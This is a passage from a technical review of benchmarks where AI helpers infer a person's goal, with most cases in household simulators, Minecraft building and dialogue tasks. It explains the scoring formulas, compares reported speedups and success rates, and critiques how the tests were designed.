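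If a subgoal is part of a proposed goal but lies beyond the 15 predicted steps, the planner sets the person's time to reach it at 100 steps. Suppose that putting a plate on the table is such a subgoal, that the helper could do it in 15 steps, and that moving one plate counts as one unit of change. The value is then 85p − 15 − 5, which is positive once p exceeds about 24%, so the helper can act without being certain.

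Now suppose the person will place the plate within 12 steps and the helper could do it in 6. Even if p is 1, the value is 6 − 6 − 5 = −5, so the helper leaves the plate alone. The formula favours jobs that the person won't get to soon, so the helper should be less likely to fight over a glass, as the helpers in Watch-And-Help sometimes did.

The candidate subgoals also include everything that was true at the start. If one of these is still true, it takes no effort and has a value of 0, so the helper stands still when all the alternatives have negative values. If the helper has picked up a fork that nobody needs, putting it back is worth 5 points minus one for each step. The helper will return the fork if that takes fewer than five steps and no other subgoal has a higher value.

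The formula can also favour handing objects to the person. When the helper doesn't know which table the person will use, "a plate is on the kitchen table" occurs in only some of the proposals, while "the person is holding a plate" may occur in nearly all of them. Nothing led the planners in Watch-And-Help to favour this cautious move.

### Setting a table for three

One of the test episodes shows how the evidence builds up. The person wants to set the kitchen table for three.

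At step 2, the person is walking towards the dishwasher. The helper doesn't move yet, but it drops proposals that involve nearby apples and salmon, since someone who wanted those would have picked them up instead.

At step 8, the person takes a fork out of the dishwasher. Only two of the five tasks involve forks, setting the table and loading the dishwasher, and someone taking a fork out presumably isn't loading the dishwasher. That leaves the 12 table-setting goals, all of which include a plate. At step 9, the helper sets off to fetch a plate, although it doesn't yet know which table the person will use or how many people will be eating.

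At step 10, the person walks towards the kitchen table, which shows where the place settings will go. Six possible goals remain, because the person could be setting the table for one, two or three people with either kind of glass. As the person fetches more objects, the helper raises its estimate to three place settings, gradually enough to avoid picking up too many objects.

The researchers selected this successful example, but it shows why this test can reward partial knowledge. The helper took its first useful action when it knew the task but not the exact goal.

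### What goal inference adds

The researchers tested the helpers in 100 episodes, in two apartments that they had left out of training, with the same step limit as in Watch-And-Help. A told-goal helper achieved an average speedup of 1.29. Among the helpers that had to manage without the goal, the full method in *NOPA* had the highest speedup. It beat the random-goal helper and the most-likely-goal helper, which uses the same network. It also beat two others:

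- The voting helper uses the full method's goal inference, makes a plan for each remaining proposal and takes the most common first action.

- The empowerment helper draws 20 goals at random at every step and pursues the subgoal that occurs most often on the way to them.

The empowerment helper's speedup was low, which *NOPA* takes as evidence that effective help requires goal inference. The result supports the idea that few actions in these apartments suit every goal. But the helper doesn't calculate empowerment as Du and colleagues defined it, and it is probably not the best goal-blind helper. Because it draws new goals at every step, it may keep switching what it fetches. If it draws evenly from all 661 goals, about 95% of its draws involve the dishwasher or the fridge, whatever the person is doing. A stronger goal-blind helper would keep to one useful plan and account for how common each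 task is.

The full method beat the most-likely-goal helper by more when the network had trained on 300 episodes instead of 6,000 and made worse guesses. Removing the planning check reduced the speedup because the helper took much longer to settle on the right goal. Replacing the network's proposals with random ones also reduced the speedup.

The helper that is told the goal uses the older planner from Watch-And-Help rather than the formula above, so the gap between it and the full method reflects the different planners as well as the missing information. Giving the newer planner 20 copies of the true goal would separate the two effects.

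When the researchers removed the term for disturbing the apartment, the speedup fell only slightly, but the helper made 11.2% more unnecessary changes. Someone living there would probably consider this a larger problem than the speedup suggests. As in Watch-And-Help, wrong help lowers the speedup only by wasting time, so the researchers had to measure the mess separately.

### Language models that infer the goal

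*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained network with the language model GPT-4o and kept the 2023 planner. At each step, GPT-4o proposes enough new goals to bring the total to 20, then estimates how well each one explains the person's latest action. The helper updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and drops any goal below 10%. At most ten goals can remain, and if all 20 fit equally well, each has a probability of 5% and all are dropped.

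This helper achieved a speedup of 27.7% over 20 episodes. Asking GPT-4o for 20 goals at every step, based only on the current state and action, gave 6.8%. Both helpers used the same planner and language model, so the improvement must come from how *AutoToM* accumulates and weighs the evidence. Choosing a goal at random gave an average speedup of 6.3%, but it slowed the person down in half of the episodes.

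Repeatedly querying a large model can make a helper too slow to be useful. *MindZero* trains a small language model to list possible goals and their probabilities in one pass. It also doesn't need labelled goals, which a simulator can provide but an ordinary household can't.

During training, the small model reads what is in the apartment and what the person has done so far. It lists several goals, gives each a probability q, and receives the reward

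R = Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | goalᵢ) + log P(goalᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

The first part in the brackets is higher when the goals explain the person's actions, and the second is higher when those goals are plausible on their own. The last term, called entropy, rewards the model for spreading its probability over several goals.

For a given list, the reward is highest when each q is proportional to P(actions | goal) × P(goal), as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose that product is 0.3 for setting the table and 0.1 for loading the dishwasher. Probabilities of 75% and 25% give a reward of log 0.4, or −0.92. Putting all the probability on setting the table gives log 0.3, or −1.20, so overconfidence lowers the reward.

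Without the plausibility term, the model could get a high reward by proposing a goal that includes every object in the apartment, since that goal would explain almost anything the person did. The term gives low scores to such goals and to other implausible ones, such as putting an apple in the dishwasher.

In the apartments, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, supplies the two probabilities. The training therefore relies on that model's estimates of what people are likely to do rather than on human labels of the goals.

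The table shows the speedups that *MindZero* reports for the household test. Every helper uses the 2023 planner, and the last three rows show results with part of the training method removed.

| Source of the goal estimates | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, before this training | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, after this training | 19.1% |
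| The same, without the plausibility term | 17.0% |
| The same, with one goal instead of several | 10.3% |
| The same, without the entropy term | 5.2% |

The trained model did better than Qwen3-235B, the model that had graded it, while using less than a fifth of the computation. This makes sense if judging whether a goal explains someone's behaviour is easier than coming up with the right goal. Results were worse without the entropy term than with only one goal, which suggests that listing alternatives helps little if the model gives nearly all the probability to one of them too early.

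The method works better with some small models than with others. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B from 1.7% to 17.4%, but Llama-3.2-3B only from 2.3% to 4.3%. Llama-3.2-3B couldn't write its answers in the required format, so the researchers first trained it on answers from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. It seems to have learned the poor guesses in those answers along with the format.

The test was small, with 16 episodes run three times each, so the difference between 19.1% and Gemini-3-Flash's 17.7% means little. The large models also had to answer without extended reasoning to keep them fast enough. Although *MindZero* describes the training and test apartments as different, its appendix lists one apartment in both sets.

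### Changing guesses too often

*MindZero* also includes a simpler helping task. In a ten-by-ten grid, the person wants to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other, so there are 28 possible pairs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup because their guesses about the pair kept changing. The helper turned towards one object, then another, and the person finished before the helper picked anything up. The trained models achieved speedups of 23.0% and 24.5%.

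A helper that acts on its guesses therefore needs them to be stable as well as accurate. A planner could provide some of that stability by not changing course for a slightly better guess. The comparison also favours the trained models, because their instructions included a hint, not given to the large models, that the person always picks up the nearer object first.

### Comparing the three studies

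The three studies use the name Online Watch-And-Help for somewhat different tests.

| Study | Test episodes | Tasks | Random-goal speedup | Best speedup without the true goal | Told-goal speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NOPA* | 100 | Five | Shown only in a chart | Shown only in a chart | 129% |
| *AutoToM* | 20 | Four | 6.3% | 27.7% | Not reported |
| *MindZero* | 16 | Four | −2.2% | 19.1% | Not reported |

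Both later studies leave out the snacks. *AutoToM* also changes the goals. For example, the table is set for at most two people, and the fridge must hold two to five of each kind of food. The 2023 helper isn't told that there are five types of task, though its network could learn this from labelled examples. By contrast, the prompt in *MindZero* lists the five types and states that everything goes to the same place. It also lists what is inside the fridge and the cabinets, although the paper calls the household test partially observable.

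A score of 27.7% therefore doesn't show that one method is better than another that scores 19.1%. Neither later study tests the 2023 network on its own version of the tasks, so it isn't clear whether language models infer these goals better than a small network trained to do so. Without results for a helper that is told the goal, we also can't tell how much room for improvement remains. If such a helper scored anywhere near 129% in the newer versions, the best helpers that infer the goal would still be far below it.

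*MindZero* tested its helper with 12 students, who each completed four household tasks. Participants averaged about 70 steps per task alone, 69 with the untrained Qwen3-4B, 58 with the trained version and 56 with Gemini-3-Flash. The three helpers' average speedups were 2.6%, 19.7% and 23.4%, and the difference between the trained model and Gemini wasn't statistically significant. The untrained model slowed people down on two of the four tasks, while the trained one saved them 3 to 19 steps on every task.

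## Household tests with limited abilities and ambiguous requests

In Watch-And-Help and its online version, the person works without speaking and is physically able to do every part of the task. Many people who need help at home can't do everything themselves, and most would say something to a helper. Adding speech or limited abilities to the test could make the person's goal easier or harder to infer. A request might give the helper information it would otherwise have to work out, or it might make sense only to someone who already knows the goal. Someone who tugs at a microwave door they can't open shows what they need, but someone who picks up a fork by mistake gives the helper misleading evidence.

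### Helping only where the person is stuck

*Smart Help* takes place in simulated kitchens, where a simulated person makes coffee, cooks a potato or tidies up. The person has six abilities, each rated from 0 to 1: how high they can reach, how much they can lift, and how well they can open, close, switch on and switch off objects. The helper receives a list of visible objects and characters, and has to infer the person's abilities and current goal. Each goal is one part of the task, such as getting the potato into the microwave. It usually lasts a few steps, so the helper infers it from a short window of recent behaviour.

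The helper earns 20 points for completing a goal for the person but loses 30 if the person could have managed alone, so unnecessary help loses 10 points overall. If p is the probability that the person can't manage alone, and we ignore the small deduction for each step, helping gains points on average when 20p is greater than 10(1 − p), or when p is above one third. The 30-point penalty represents the discomfort of having a robot take over. The designers chose its size and tested the helpers only with simulated people.

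A planner given the true goal finished 59.3% of the tasks within the 30-step limit. A similar planner finished 17.8% with inferred goals and 4.3% with random ones. The full method, which feeds its estimates of goals and abilities into a learned policy, finished 48.3%. Success therefore seems to depend heavily on how a helper acts on an uncertain guess, as well as on how accurate the guess is.

Adding the penalty late in training raised the score for necessary help from 0.455 to 0.498 and barely changed the success rate. A helper trained with the penalty from the start had a success rate of only 18.1%, compared with 41.9% without the penalty, perhaps because it learned to avoid helping before it learned to help well. The score for necessary help is hard to interpret. The published formula counts failed tasks as zero, so the score should not exceed the success rate, but for several helpers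 it does.

The test also leaves out seven combinations of task and abilities in which the person could finish alone. These would have shown whether the helper can recognise that someone doesn't need help.

In one example from *Smart Help*, a person carrying a potato tries to open the microwave and fails. The failure shows both what they want to open and that they can't. A helper could wait for a failed action and then perform it, without knowing what the person is cooking. *Smart Help* doesn't compare against such a helper, so its results don't show how much better it is to infer the goal in advance.

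### Help that suits almost any goal

*Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tests a helper that sees only colour and depth images from its own viewpoint and has to work out what its partner wants and can do. The partners include a child who can't reach above 1.5 metres, a wheelchair user, a frail person with one sixth of the usual strength, and someone walking a bicycle, accompanied by a child who may run away. An action beyond a partner's limits sometimes succeeds, with a probability that falls exponentially the further it exceeds them, so the helper can't tell from one success or failure what the partner can do.

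In most of the eight tasks, the pair has to find about ten objects and carry them to a particular place. For example, the partner may want all the fruit plus one unrelated object. The main score is the percentage of wanted objects that the pair delivers in time. A second score, goal inference accuracy, is the percentage of the helper's delivered objects that the partner wanted.

The table shows five of the tasks. The first four helper columns give the percentage of wanted objects delivered, and the last two give goal inference accuracy. The language-model helper uses GPT-4 and a program that recognises the partner's actions.

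| Task | Partner alone | Random helper | Handwritten rules | Language model | Accuracy: rules | Accuracy: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner without physical limits | 53 | 52 | 64 | 65 | 15 | 25 |
| Child, objects in high places | 30 | 27 | 35 | 38 | 29 | 29 |
| Wheelchair user, blocked rooms | 7 | 21 | 44 | 42 | 17 | 47 |
| Shopping with a bicycle | 37 | 39 | 49 | 58 | 44 | 74 |
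| Frail person moving furniture | 17 | 48 | 65 | 69 | – | – |

When a person's abilities are limited, a helper can be useful without inferring their goal. With the wheelchair user, the rule-based helper raised deliveries from 7% to 44%, although the user wanted only 17% of the objects the helper delivered. Du and colleagues note that a good strategy is to clear the obstacles first, which helps wherever the person is going. When moving house, the helper doesn't have to guess which objects matter, because every piece of furniture goes on the truck. Even a helper that chose its plans at random nearly tripled the deliveries in that task.

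Shopping is different because the helper has to know what to buy. The language-model helper was much more accurate than the rules there, and it and its partner delivered 58% of the objects, close to the 61% achieved with a helper that was told the goal. In one episode, the language-model helper first picked up a container, which would be useful whatever its partner wanted. After seeing the partner take an apple, it collected other fruit.

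The helper that was told the goal also had perfect object recognition and knew how much of the task was finished, so knowing the goal doesn't fully explain its lead over the others. In the blocked rooms, for instance, the helpers based on language models often fetched objects themselves and left their partner stuck behind the obstacles. They could have done better without learning more about the goal.

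### Requests that depend on earlier actions

*HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) adds a spoken request, which the helper receives as text. The helper first reads what a simulated person has done, such as taking fruit out of the fridge and putting it on the countertop. The person then asks, "can you hand me that one on the table please?" The person is about to slice the fruit, so the right object is the knife. The home contains more than 200 movable objects, and the helper must do what the person meant within 40 actions.

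The simulated person chooses words by weighing brevity against the chance of being misunderstood. Four levels of difficulty separate the kinds of reasoning the helper needs:

- At level 1, only the intended objects fit the words. "Bring me the plate on the dining table" is enough if any plate there will do.
- At level 2, other objects fit the words, but only the intended ones would also help with the person's goal.
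- At level 3, the helper also has to consider why the person chose those words. Someone who wanted the less obvious of two useful objects would probably have said more.
- At level 4, several possibilities remain even after all this, so the helper needs more information.

At level 1, the helper doesn't need to infer the goal because of what the person says. The same is true in PARTNR, where the helper is given the task. At level 2, the person's words and the goal each rule out only some of the objects, so the helper needs both.

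In the original data, the simulated person chose words for a listener who already knew the goal, so some level 3 requests didn't contain enough information for anyone else. Human participants got only 36% of them right. Wan and colleagues then released a second version with 116,146 episodes, fewer types of goal and clearer evidence of the goal in the person's earlier actions. The table shows success rates, in per cent, when the helper could see every object.

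| Level | People | Similar-object rule | Learned model | Learned model, told the goal | Learned model, told the subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 26 | 69 |
| 2 | 80 | 64 | 29 | 35 | 67 |
| 3 | 40 | 39 | 13 | 24 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 29 | 15 | 24 | 32 |

The learned model did better at the three harder levels when it was told the goal. But it failed most level 1 requests, which require no goal inference. Many of its failures therefore had causes other than trouble inferring the goal.

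The similar-object rule selects objects of the same kind as those the person has just handled. It also has the exact logical meaning of the request and a planner to carry it out. In the first version, it succeeded on 28% of level 2 requests, compared with 80% for people. In the second, it reached 64% and nearly matched people at levels 3 and 4. Making the requests answerable also made them easier to guess without understanding the person's goal.

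Explicitly inferring the person's intention still seems to help. In *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to predict what the person was asking for before choosing any actions. It succeeded 64.5% of the time on average, more often than both GPT-4 Turbo with step-by-step prompts and models that went straight from the request to actions.

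*CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah et al., 2026) compared that kind of prompting with a method that turns each of the person's actions into a short description and a generated picture. It found no significant difference across 400 episodes and four language models, including GPT-5. The pictures came from text the models already had, so they added no new evidence about the goal. Results depended mainly on the model and on how ambiguous the request was. *SMH-Bench* (2026) found a similar effect of ambiguity in smart homes, where 13 language models handled explicit commands fairly well but were unreliable at resolving ambiguous ones.

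### Combining words, actions and questions

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) simulates a person who states a preference, such as a sweet and healthy meal, and then takes turns with a robot to prepare it. The robot sees every action but doesn't have a list of possible recipes. A language model proposes dishes that fit both the words and the actions, and a planner looks for steps that suit the most plausible dishes.

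The robot can also ask a question, such as whether the person wants red or white sauce. It chooses the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, and asks when

H > C × log n

where H is the entropy of its beliefs about the goal, n is the number of plausible goals, and C is the current cost of interrupting. If all n goals are equally likely, H equals log n, so dividing H by log n puts the robot's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. The cost is highest just after a question and then falls, which keeps the robot from asking several in a row.

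The researchers ran 967 simulations with 30 recipes, which took 22.7 steps on average. The table shows how many unnecessary steps the robot added and how often its best guess, or one of its best three, was correct.

| What the robot used | Extra steps | Best guess correct | Correct dish in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | 13.1 | 56% | 87% |
| Actions | 11.8 | 50% | 87% |
| Preferences and actions | 4.9 | 58% | 98% |
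| Preferences, actions and questions | 4.1 | 75% | 99% |
| The same, with a larger language model | 3.1 | 79% | 99% |

Combining words with actions hardly improved the best guess, but it removed more than half of the extra steps. The correct dish was nearly always among the top three guesses, so a robot can choose ingredients those dishes share. Planning may also explain part of the reduction in steps, since the robot that used only preferences chose one action at a time.

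About two questions per meal then raised the accuracy of the robot's best guess from 58% to 75%. Speech made goal inference easier here mostly because the robot could choose what to find out. However, the simulated person didn't make mistakes or change their mind. The paper also states that when the robot could ask questions, its last wrong guess came 6–7% of the way through on average. That is hard to reconcile with a best guess that was wrong at least a fifth of the time.

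Three trials with a real robot show how a vague preference can mislead it. One participant asked for "something quick" and began making a smoothie. The robot correctly expected a fruit dish, but started blending before it had fetched all the ingredients. The robot also took 12 to 14 seconds to choose each step.

### Deciding what to tell the person

In Ying, Jha and colleagues' *GOMA* (2024), the helper talks both to find out what the person wants and to save them time. The person and the helper share a VirtualHome apartment, but neither can see everything. The person asks for help with part of the task, and the helper uses the request and the person's actions to infer the full goal. It also estimates where the person thinks objects are.

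Before speaking, the helper compares a plan for the person based on what they probably believe now with one based on what they would believe after hearing a particular fact. The value of sharing the fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the plans, a measure of how much they differ, minus a penalty for speaking. The helper values a question in the same way, by how much the answer would change its own plan.

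Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone looking for a plate is equally likely to try any of four places, but will go straight to the right one if the helper tells them where it is. The divergence is log 4, or about 1.39. This exceeds a penalty of 0.5 for speaking, so the helper should tell them. If they were already 90% likely to go to the right place, the divergence would be only about 0.11 and the helper should stay quiet. The formula measures how much the plan would change, not how many steps the person would save, so the helper could end up giving a message that changes their route without shortening it much.

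The helper needs to know the person's goal to make this comparison, because the location of the plates matters only to someone who needs plates. In one example, the helper infers that the person wants two plates and two forks, sees the person open the fridge, and tells them that the plates are on the coffee table.

Ying and colleagues tested this in 25 simulated scenarios, each run three times. The person and helper finished in 20.1 steps on average, a speedup of 55.8% over the person alone. A different helper mentioned random objects the person didn't know about. It sent 5.4 messages per task, most of them irrelevant, but did slightly better than a silent helper because it occasionally mentioned something useful.

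Twelve people then did five tasks each, one alone and four with different helpers. The goal-inferring helper again produced the largest speedup, but the one that mentioned random objects was no better than the silent one because participants had begun to ignore its messages. The simulated person didn't tire of irrelevant messages, so the simulation overstated the value of a helper that talks without knowing the goal.

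People also judged how well the helpers understood them by what the helpers said. A rival helper based on a language model inferred goals by the same method but reported only its own progress, and participants thought it didn't understand what they wanted. The study ran only 12 trials per helper, too few to show small differences, and it didn't include a helper that was told the goal.

### Mistakes that look like choices

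Some people know what they want to do but lose track while doing it. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the mistakes that people with dementia or brain injuries make in everyday tasks. Someone making instant coffee might use a fork for the sugar, or never stir the cup. The program being tested is told the task and sees the actions one at a time. After each action, it has to judge whether the person has just made a mistake and, if so, what kind. The test doesn't measure whether the program can help, because it never intervenes.

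The simulated person follows a model from neuropsychology in which each part of a task has an activation level:

activation = 0.48 × 0.8^k + random noise

Here k increases by one with each part of the task. If the activation is too low, the person skips that part, so later parts are more likely to be forgotten. Otherwise, the person may make another mistake, such as using the wrong object or repeating an action. The researchers set the numbers to match error rates in clinical studies. The 20,000 episodes cover 50 tasks and nine types of error, and 8,000 of the episodes contain no errors.

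On a subset of 60 episodes, people raised their first alarm at the right step in 73% of the episodes with a mistake before the end, and raised a false alarm in 17% of the correct ones. The larger language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised the first alarm at the right step in 42–50% when they could reason at length, but raised false alarms in 30–77% of the correct episodes. The best model trained for the task got 38% right on the full test set of 500 episodes, with false alarms in 12% of the correct ones. It was good at detecting when someone looked in the wrong place, but never raised its first alarm at the right step when someone used the wrong tool.

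Knowing a person's goal isn't enough to recognise their mistakes. One program received a formal description of the goal and raised an alarm whenever the person's actions made the shortest remaining plan longer. It raised false alarms in 62% of the episodes where the person made no mistake, because people often do things in a reasonable order that isn't the shortest.

These mistakes would be a larger problem for a helper that had to infer the goal. The helper can see when someone fails to open a microwave, but if someone picks up a fork instead of a spoon, the action succeeds and looks like evidence that they want a fork. One such mistake could make the helper in *NOPA* drop the right goal. *HelpMeOut* avoids this problem by naming the task. Running the same episodes without naming the task would test whether a helper can tell a mistake from an unfamiliar goal.

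## IGLU: building in Minecraft from typed instructions

In IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding), a pair of competitions held in 2021 and 2022, a person describes a structure in typed messages and the helper has to build it. The person can't touch the blocks, whereas in most of the household tests the person does part of the work and the helper can learn from watching.

### An architect who can't build

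*Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft* (Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier, 2019) introduced the original task as a game for two people, an architect and a builder. The architect sees a target structure made of coloured blocks. The builder has 120 blocks in six colours and an empty building area 11 blocks long, 11 wide and 9 high. The architect can watch from any angle but can't move blocks. The two communicate only by text chat, and either can write at any time. They finish when the builder's structure matches the target, wherever it stands in the building area and whichever way it faces.

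The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus contains the records of 509 games that forty volunteers played with 150 different structures. An average game took just under nine minutes. The architect sent about 22 messages and the builder about eight, most of them very short. Structures averaged 23.5 blocks, but builders placed or removed blocks about 50 times per game, partly because of mistakes. More than half of the structures also contained floating blocks, which the builder can make only by adding a support and then removing it.

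Architects often avoided giving instructions block by block. One described a shape as "either a chicken or a gun turret", and another invented a name for a shape and reused it. Builders asked questions, such as whether a shape was flat, and reported when they ran out of a colour. Some went ahead without being told what to do next. One wrote "I think I know what you want. Let me try" and kept building, inferring part of the target that the architect hadn't yet described.

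In the same year, Gray, Srinet and colleagues (2019) released *CraftAssist*, a Minecraft bot that takes requests from players, along with tools for recording the conversations. It has no fixed goal or score. Players decide what to ask for and judge the result themselves, which resembles everyday help but makes bots hard to compare. IGLU's organisers used CraftAssist's software to collect data, and Laidlaw and colleagues used its houses in their silent building game.

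### IGLU's world and data

The 2021 competition had one task for writing the architect's instructions and another for building from them. The builder was "silent", meaning it couldn't ask questions. The organisers had also planned a task for a builder that could ask, but postponed it because it was too difficult.

For the second competition, *IGLU 2022* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2022) replaced the architect task with one about asking questions, and Minecraft with a simpler grid world that ran about 20 times as fast when producing images. The builder sees a small picture from its own viewpoint, a compass, its remaining blocks and the chat. It can walk, jump, turn, choose a colour, and place or break a block.

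*IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes two datasets collected from online workers. The first contains 127 complete games with 31 target structures, including 811 instructions and 126 builder questions. The workers took turns without having to be online together, so different people could play the same role during one game.

The second set is larger and easier to collect. A worker received a partly built structure, spent one minute changing it however they liked, and then wrote an instruction for repeating the changes. Another worker either followed the instruction or marked it as unclear and asked a question. This produced 8,136 instructions, of which 1,056 (13%) were unclear. For example, one worker asked for four blocks to the east of the highest block, and the other replied, "Which color blocks?"

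### Scoring the overlap with the target

The 2022 building score measures how much of the finished structure matches the target. In the published algorithm, a program tries the structure in four orientations and at every horizontal position. It counts the blocks that match the target in both place and colour, and keeps the largest count, m. If the builder placed b blocks and the target has t, the score is

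F1 = 2m / (b + t)

Suppose the target is a row of three red blocks with a blue block on top of one end. The builder makes the row in a different corner, facing another way, puts a green block on top, and leaves an extra red block beside the row. The best alignment matches the three red blocks. The builder placed five blocks and the target has four, so F1 is (2 × 3)/(5 + 4), or 0.67. Five more unmatched blocks would lower F1 to 6/14, or 0.43. For an instruction that starts from a partly built structure, the score compares only the changes, including blocks the builder should remove.

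This penalises wrong help, but it can give credit for blocks in the wrong place. The architect doesn't mind where the first row goes in an empty area, but position matters when they ask for three blocks beside a tower.

### A winner that built at random

A builder could win the 2021 contest while understanding little of the conversation. *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first-placed entry was a modified random agent. When it changed colour, it usually chose one mentioned in the chat, but otherwise it acted at random. Its completion score was 0.365, compared with 0.34 for the runner-up, which used a neural network to predict the target from the conversation. Three judges who watched videos of both also strongly preferred the random agent.

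The winner knew only the target's colours, so it was helping almost without knowing the goal. The scoring may have helped it, because the organisers scored each episode at its best moment, which they later concluded favoured random behaviour. In 2022, they scored only the final structure.

The table shows the 2022 results, averaged over 96 tasks with two attempts each.

| Entry | Method | F1 |
|---|---|---|
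| Brain Agent | One policy, trained by reinforcement learning, turns images and instructions into actions | 0.254 |
| MHB-Pegasus | The baseline with a better language model | 0.178 |
| MHB-Tuned | The baseline with a different change to its language component | 0.156 |
| MHB, the organisers' baseline | A language model predicts the blocks, a script puts them in order, and a learned policy places them | 0.150 |

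Misunderstood instructions are only part of the reason these scores are low. Kiseleva and colleagues had also trained a builder that received the target structure, much like a told-goal helper. It could place or remove a single block correctly in almost 90% of attempts, but it finished the whole structure in only 25%. Those structures were randomly generated, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the competition scores. Still, a builder could understand every instruction and fail because it made mistakes while building.

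The runner-up's new language model wrote building commands that matched the correct ones much more closely, raising a measure of text overlap from 0.3 to 0.95. But the overall building score rose only from 0.150 to 0.178.

The organisers then had people act as architects for Brain Agent, MHB-Pegasus and the baseline. In each of 45 trials, a participant played the same task with two of the three and chose the better one. Brain Agent won 17 of its 30 comparisons, the baseline 15 of 28, and MHB-Pegasus 13 of 32. Mohanty and colleagues see some agreement with the automatic scores, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. The baseline also beat MHB-Pegasus nine to six in their 15 direct comparisons, despite having a lower F1 score.

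None of the agents completed a task. One participant asked for three blue blocks and got them, but they faced the wrong way. When the participant asked the agent to fix this, it began building and destroying blocks at random. Other participants complained about blocks in the wrong place, a mistake that the automatic score does not always reflect.

### When to ask, and what

The language track of the 2022 competition tested asking for clarification separately from building. A program first had to decide whether an instruction was clear enough to follow. Most instructions are clear, so a program that never asked for clarification would be right 87% of the time on the published test set. The organisers calculated F1 separately for clear and unclear instructions and averaged the two, which gives a program that never asks a score of 0.47. The top three entries scored 0.766, 0.761 and 0.757.

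It is hard to say how much better a program could do, because people disagree about which instructions are unclear. When three workers relabelled 100 instructions, their agreement was only "fair" on a standard scale.

Second, the program had to find the right question for an unclear instruction by ranking a pool of questions people had asked. It earned 1 if the question written for that instruction came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The top three teams averaged 0.58.

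Shi, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *When and What to Ask Through World States and Text Instructions*, describe the entry that came third at deciding when to ask. It combined a language model that processed the conversation with a network that processed the grid of blocks. For ranking questions, their best method was much simpler. It used a standard search formula to favour questions that shared words with the instruction, and sorted the rest from shortest to longest. This scored about 0.38, compared with 0.21 to 0.30 for the neural rankers they report in detail.

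Shorter questions tend to be more general, so putting them first can raise the score even if the program can't identify what is missing. The score also counts only one person's question as correct, although people may ask other sensible questions about the same instruction.

Nobody answered the questions that the programs chose, so the track couldn't measure whether asking led to a better building. It also didn't penalize asking. If an instruction leaves out the colour and all six are equally likely, a builder that guesses has a one in six chance of being right, so with no penalty it should always ask. With a real person, it would have to weigh the improvement against the interruption, as Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot does.

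### What the builder doesn't know

IGLU meets the first condition for a test of goal inference. Only the architect knows the target, so the silent builder is uncertain about the goal, unlike a cook in Overcooked-AI. IGLU also has far too many possible structures for one plan to suit them all. In the original building area, a builder can choose from 7,623 block placements and removals.

But almost all the builder's evidence about the target comes from words the architect wrote to explain it. The builder doesn't have to infer a person's goal from things they do for their own purposes, such as taking a fork out of the dishwasher. It also has less reason to act early than a helper in Online Watch-And-Help, because the architect can't build and will still need every block when the builder finishes thinking.

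For the same reason, the test can't measure how well a helper shares work. The builder does all the building, so it never has to leave a job for the person or avoid undoing what they have just done. Speedup is also meaningless here, because the architect would never finish alone. A high IGLU score would be good evidence that a helper could follow instructions, but only weak evidence that it could join someone who was already building.

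MindCraft, a Minecraft-based task that Bara and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead gives each player part of the knowledge that the pair needs, so both need to share and ask for information. That makes it a better test of how partners keep track of each other's knowledge, but also less like an assistance game.

### Language models since 2022

The IGLU scores are now out of date. Agents have become much better at Minecraft itself, and *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes agents that can finish the game. But finishing the game is a fixed goal, so nobody has to explain it during play.

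Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *BAP v2*, return to the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. A model reads the conversation and the structure so far, then predicts which blocks the human builder placed or removed next. The model doesn't have to walk around, so poor movement can't lower its score. The revised test gives credit for the right structure in a different place only when the building area is empty and the instruction leaves the position open. The scores below are F1 in per cent.

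| Model | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network from 2020 | 21 | 27 |
| GPT-4, given examples | 39 | – |
| Nebula, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 39 | About 47 |
| Llama-CRAFTS, trained on human and synthetic conversations | – | 53 |

Most of the remaining difficulty is spatial. On the revised test, the 2020 network scored 62 for choosing the right colours but only 28 for choosing the right locations. Models trained only on human conversations did even worse on simpler, computer-generated conversations. Jayannavar and colleagues therefore added synthetic conversations that teach basic spatial relations, which improved results on both kinds of conversation. GPT-4 and the small Llama models are old by late-2026 standards, so the score of 53 is weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do.

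The revised test also has less uncertainty about the goal. The researchers removed 418 of the original 1,616 items because it wasn't clear what the builder should do next. In some, the architect had asked for a rectangle without giving its size or colour. Removing these items makes sense in a test of following instructions, since a model can't be expected to match an arbitrary guess, but a good helper would have responded to them by asking a question or making a cautious start.

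*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tested 15 newer models on a task that splits knowledge of the target structure among three directors. Each director sees one wall and describes it to a builder, who can place a block, remove one or ask for clarification. As in IGLU, one side knows the target and the other builds it, but no single director knows the whole target. Models with stronger reasoning didn't reliably coordinate better, and better messages from individual directors didn't guarantee a better structure.

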